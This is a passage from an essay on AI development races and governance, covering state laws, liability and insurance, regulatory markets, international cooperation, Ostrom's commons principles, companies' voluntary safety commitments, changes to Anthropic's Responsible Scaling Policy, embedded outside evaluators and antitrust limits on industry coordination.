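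These laws have gaps, however. In California and New York, a well-funded newcomer with little revenue avoids the heaviest duties, even if its model is as capable as any other company's. The state laws also may not last. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and KPMG (2026) warns that some state laws could face challenges under a presidential executive order. The EU Act exempts AI used solely for military or national security purposes, which leaves out much of the race between countries.

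### What markets reward and what they miss

A company may take care to make its products safe even if no regulator tells it to. If customers know how safe a product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it. A serious failure can also damage the company's reputation and lead to lawsuits. Askell and colleagues conclude that a company has good reason to consider these risks in advance if it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years.

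For markets to reward safety, customers have to be able to see the risk. Someone who buys access to an AI model can tell whether it writes good code, but usually not whether it would help a stranger build a weapon. Askell and colleagues point out that customers could wait to see which systems fail, but that leaves everyone exposed in the meantime and doesn't help if the first failure is irreversible. A company that expects a sudden leap in capability may also care little about what today's customers think.

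Harm to third parties is a deeper problem because better information does not solve it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have harmed pedestrians who had no part in the drivers' choice of car. Similarly, a court may buy software that predicts reoffending, and the defendants harmed by its errors have no say in the purchase.

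Liability law can make a company pay for such harm, but it cannot take more than the company has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. If removing the risk cost $1 billion, society would avoid $10 billion in expected harm, but the company would spend far more than the $100 million it saved. Askell and colleagues add that some harms, such as declining trust in online information, are too diffuse to attribute to any one company.

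Insurance could make a company pay for a distant risk now, provided insurers charge careless developers more. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, under which victims would not have to prove negligence. It also proposes larger punitive damages to address catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. This makes sense because a court can collect damages after a small accident, but a catastrophe may leave no solvent company to sue.

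In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. If such exclusions spread, companies will have less chance to lower their premiums by being careful with AI. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but a revised EU product liability law that covers software is due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. California has taken a smaller step with SB 813. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes the bill as creating a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a court can take an audit into account, but the audit does not settle the case.

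### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) try to combine a government's power to compel with a market's ability to innovate. They first proposed the idea in 2019 because they thought legislatures lacked the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and industry standards bodies lacked the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

Under their plan, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve that outcome. Companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions, and the government audits their results. A regulator could hold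 licenses in several countries, which might make it easier to oversee companies that operate worldwide.

The main objection is that a company would choose and pay its own overseer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave many bad securities top ratings. Hadfield and Clark rely on government licensing and audits to prevent this. (Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme could cover.)

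That safeguard works best when failures are common enough to count. An auditor can soon tell whether a bank's fraud rate has risen, but a regulator's record is weak evidence of how well it prevents rare disasters. If a lax regulator lets its only client run a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, there is an 82% chance of no catastrophe in ten years. A strict regulator that held the risk to 0.2% would have a clean record 98% of the time. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, which takes the technical knowledge it lacked in the first place.

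No current law goes as far as the proposal, although SB 813 and the Illinois law each contain part of it. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would come closer. It would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### Cooperation between states

Neither domestic rules nor markets do much to restrain a rival state. *In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) treats the lack of cooperation among the United States, China and the European Union as a collective action problem. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, the paper finds that their divergent approaches hinder effective global governance. It draws on studies of common resources and of large-scale collective action to suggest how to design better institutions. But the lessons from common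 resources may not transfer easily, because states can train AI models in secret, whereas villagers who share a fishery can see one another's boats.

The United States, the EU and China also disagree about the purpose of AI governance. According to the German research institute GIGA, American representatives at the 2025 AI summit in Paris challenged the human-rights-centered approach that the EU favors. CERRE (2026), a European think tank, describes China as combining strong state control with private firms that serve state objectives. China could probably impose a safety rule on its laboratories more easily than the United States could, but it could order them to speed up just as easily.

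Chatham House (2026), a British foreign-affairs institute, argues that the political economy of AI makes international coordination "close to impossible" for now. It advises states and companies to prepare for an AI crisis and plan how to cooperate afterwards. This may be realistic, since governments often agree after a disaster to measures they had refused before, but it assumes the world can recover from the first crisis.

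Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) are more hopeful. They analyzed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and argue that, while Western governments focus on the competition between the United States and China, much of the world is building its own system of AI governance around shared problems. Such efforts could help countries agree on standards, where their interests mostly align, but they cannot slow a race between laboratories in other countries.

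Blomquist and colleagues warn that broad cooperation must not dilute the accountability of the most powerful states and developers. On that view, a narrow agreement between the United States and China could do more to reduce racing than a declaration with a hundred signatories, if each country could check that the other was complying.

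## Voluntary principles and industry self-organizing

In community self-organizing, participants make, monitor and enforce their own rules, without relying on the state or on market prices. The best-known evidence that it can work comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully, some for centuries, with others that had failed.

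One success was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. After years of trial and error, they settled on a rota. Each September they draw lots for a starting place, and every day each boat moves one site along. A fisher who lingers in a good spot will meet the person whose turn it is, so monitoring takes almost no effort. They settle the few disputes among themselves, often in the coffeehouse.

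Alanya meets several conditions that Ostrom found in arrangements that last. Everyone knows who may fish, and the fishers make their own rules and monitor compliance themselves. Ostrom also found that lasting arrangements usually have graduated sanctions, which start mild and get harsher if someone keeps offending. A mild penalty is enough to show others that cheats get caught, and it doesn't drive out a person who made a mistake or had a bad season.

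The two-laboratory example shows why monitoring matters so much when no state imposes fines. Suppose the laboratories, which each lose 50 in a disaster, compete again with every new model. Each stays careful until it catches the other going fast, and then races in every later round. A laboratory that cheats gains an extra 7.8 per race until its rival notices, then loses 18 per race because it gets 30 instead of 48. If the rival notices after one race, mutual care is stable when the chance of another race is at least 30% each time. If the rival takes four races to notice, that chance must be at least 74%.

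Retaliation is a crude sanction, though, because it also endangers the public. When the careful laboratory starts racing too, the chance of disaster rises from 16.4% to 20%. AI companies would need a milder sanction to start with, such as cutting a violator off from shared safety research.

### Principles before 2021

In the years before the review, companies, governments and nonprofits published dozens of statements of AI ethics. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena counted 84 in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), most of which appealed to broad values such as transparency, fairness and privacy. A few directly addressed races to develop AI. Under the Asilomar AI Principles (2017), which came out of a Future of Life Institute conference, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. In its charter (2018), OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any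 safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did.

These documents met few of Ostrom's conditions. Attendees at the Asilomar conference shared in making the rules to some extent, since it kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported, but anyone could sign the principles afterwards. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, had a clear membership but no power to punish members. Google alone wrote its 2018 principles and could change them, and in February 2025 it dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI's charter let OpenAI decide whether a rival deserved its help.

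What was missing almost everywhere was monitoring and sanctions, which matter most when a developer would profit by ignoring the principles.

### Two attempts to measure the promises

In their accounts of the review, De Neufville and Baum assess types of solution but do not report any measurements of whether companies comply with voluntary rules. Tests of compliance came later, after companies had made more specific promises to governments.

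In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator; news reports and leaks did not count.

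The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. Belonging to a group with shared expectations may have encouraged them to keep their promises, or large developers may have had more to report.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Across three indicators and 16 companies, that is about 8 of 48 possible points, all earned by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is worrying because a thief needs to steal only one dangerous model, which makes weight security close to a weakest-link problem. However, the result does not show that the other 11 companies left their weights unprotected. Some of them hardly develop models at all. Others may keep quiet about their defenses for fear of helping attackers,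 and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything publicly.

The scores therefore measure what outsiders can verify, which is probably less than what the companies do. They also don't show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company earned the same point for something it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, describing what they did about each one. They also want more precise wording. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company slightly behind could release a new model that the text didn't cover. The September text instead compared each company's new models with its own best one.

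In May 2024 leading AI companies made further promises in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

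By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, and researchers graded them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Those grades rate the written frameworks, not how faithfully companies follow them. It may also be unfair to hold a young field to standards that other industries took decades to develop. But the researchers found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them, which is a serious fault in rules that competitors are supposed to enforce.

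### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, less than three months after it ranked first. The first version, published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that the promise always had an exception. At first, it applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception. If even one other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. Many readers still took the promise as binding. Holden Karnofsky,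 who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get that impression.

Anthropic dropped the pause commitment on February 24, 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it blamed a collective action problem. It argued that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also argued that the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

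The two-laboratory example supports part of this argument, since a laboratory that is careful while the other is not gets 11.4 instead of 30. But its caution also makes a disaster somewhat less likely. A lone pause makes the world less safe only if the good the company does by staying at the frontier outweighs the risk from its own models. That may be true of Anthropic, but any laboratory could believe the same about itself.

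Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. The old policy would eventually have required security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models' weights, but this is now a recommendation. In exchange, Anthropic discloses more. It publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead.

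Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026 but had not restored the old commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost or whose help with research doubles the pace of AI progress.

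| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close** | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| **All competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument** | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed until it does |
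| **A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost** | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, where restraint is most needed. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but does not promise to. The lack of a promise also fits poorly with the Seoul commitment, which made no exception for careless rivals.

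Williams and Freund note that the rewrite also changed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The starting point could decide the outcome of an assurance game, because two companies that start out careful and relax only if the other does can stay careful indefinitely, but if each waits for the other to be careful first, they may never start.

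Williams and Freund also think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but defends the release will not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies may follow Anthropic in dropping the commitment without adopting its new disclosures. If the problem is collective action, they add, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that required little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

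They nevertheless came to a more favorable view. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they saw only three options for the company. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise formally but use the exception, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the last because the second would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. This is a reasonable defense of Anthropic's honesty, but it offers less reassurance about self-organizing, because it assumes that a company acting alone will not keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage.

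A remaining worry is that Anthropic largely assesses its own work. One of its goals was to become as good as all the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached that goal in October 2026, almost three months early. That suggests a non-binding goal can motivate real work, but Anthropic designed the test and judged the result.

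### Evaluators inside the companies

Monitoring improved in the autumn of 2026. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced arrangements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

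In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes such steps as part of a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good example puts pressure on the rest. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This would be a kind of sanction, since a careless company would lose talented staff. OpenAI's move fits the theory, but the company had other reasons to act.

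On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page political pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord has a clear membership and the beginnings of monitoring, but it is voluntary, and moral force is a weak substitute for graduated sanctions.

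Evaluators have already disagreed with a company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Under version 3.4, that finding did not by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down. A delay would require either a clear lead or rivals who could all make a strong case for their own safety.

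METR could say whether its conclusions depended on anything Anthropic had redacted, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence they were missing. In a companion assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that publishing it could speed up other developers.

Competitors need to know how carefully a company behaves, but the best evidence may also help them catch up. This makes self-organizing difficult and bears on de Neufville's point about developers' openness. A company that publishes everything, including its weights, is easy to monitor, but then anyone can build on its model, and it is no longer clear who has to follow the rules. Embedded evaluators can reveal a company's conduct while keeping its methods secret, provided that rivals trust the evaluators.

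Governments can undermine that trust if they keep the standards secret too. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish the framework it was preparing for vetting frontier models before release. Only a select group of companies would know the details. That could reassure those companies about one another, but the public could not tell whether the standard was any good.

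### Shared limits and antitrust law

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The plan comes closer to Ostrom's conditions than a general statement of principles does, because the companies would set a common rule and could check their own conduct against it.

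The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain of the next word as if choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results.

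If Kaplan is right, a laboratory could respect the limit and still race. It would also have to trust its rival's figures unless an evaluator checked them. Publishing the figures is a useful start, and the companies could probably find a better measure by combining several. They would still have to persuade Chinese developers to join, or accept that the limit applies to only some competitors.

Another of Ostrom's conditions is that governments leave participants free to organize, but antitrust law limits how far American laboratories can do so. It restricts agreements between competitors because they often harm customers, as price fixing does. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI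 and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

If that claim succeeded, it might be risky for a company even to say publicly that it would slow down if others did. An assurance game depends on such statements, so the lawsuit could discourage cooperation long before a court decides it. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work could proceed without one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, which could, for example, allow laboratories to exchange safety test results while still forbidding them to discuss prices.
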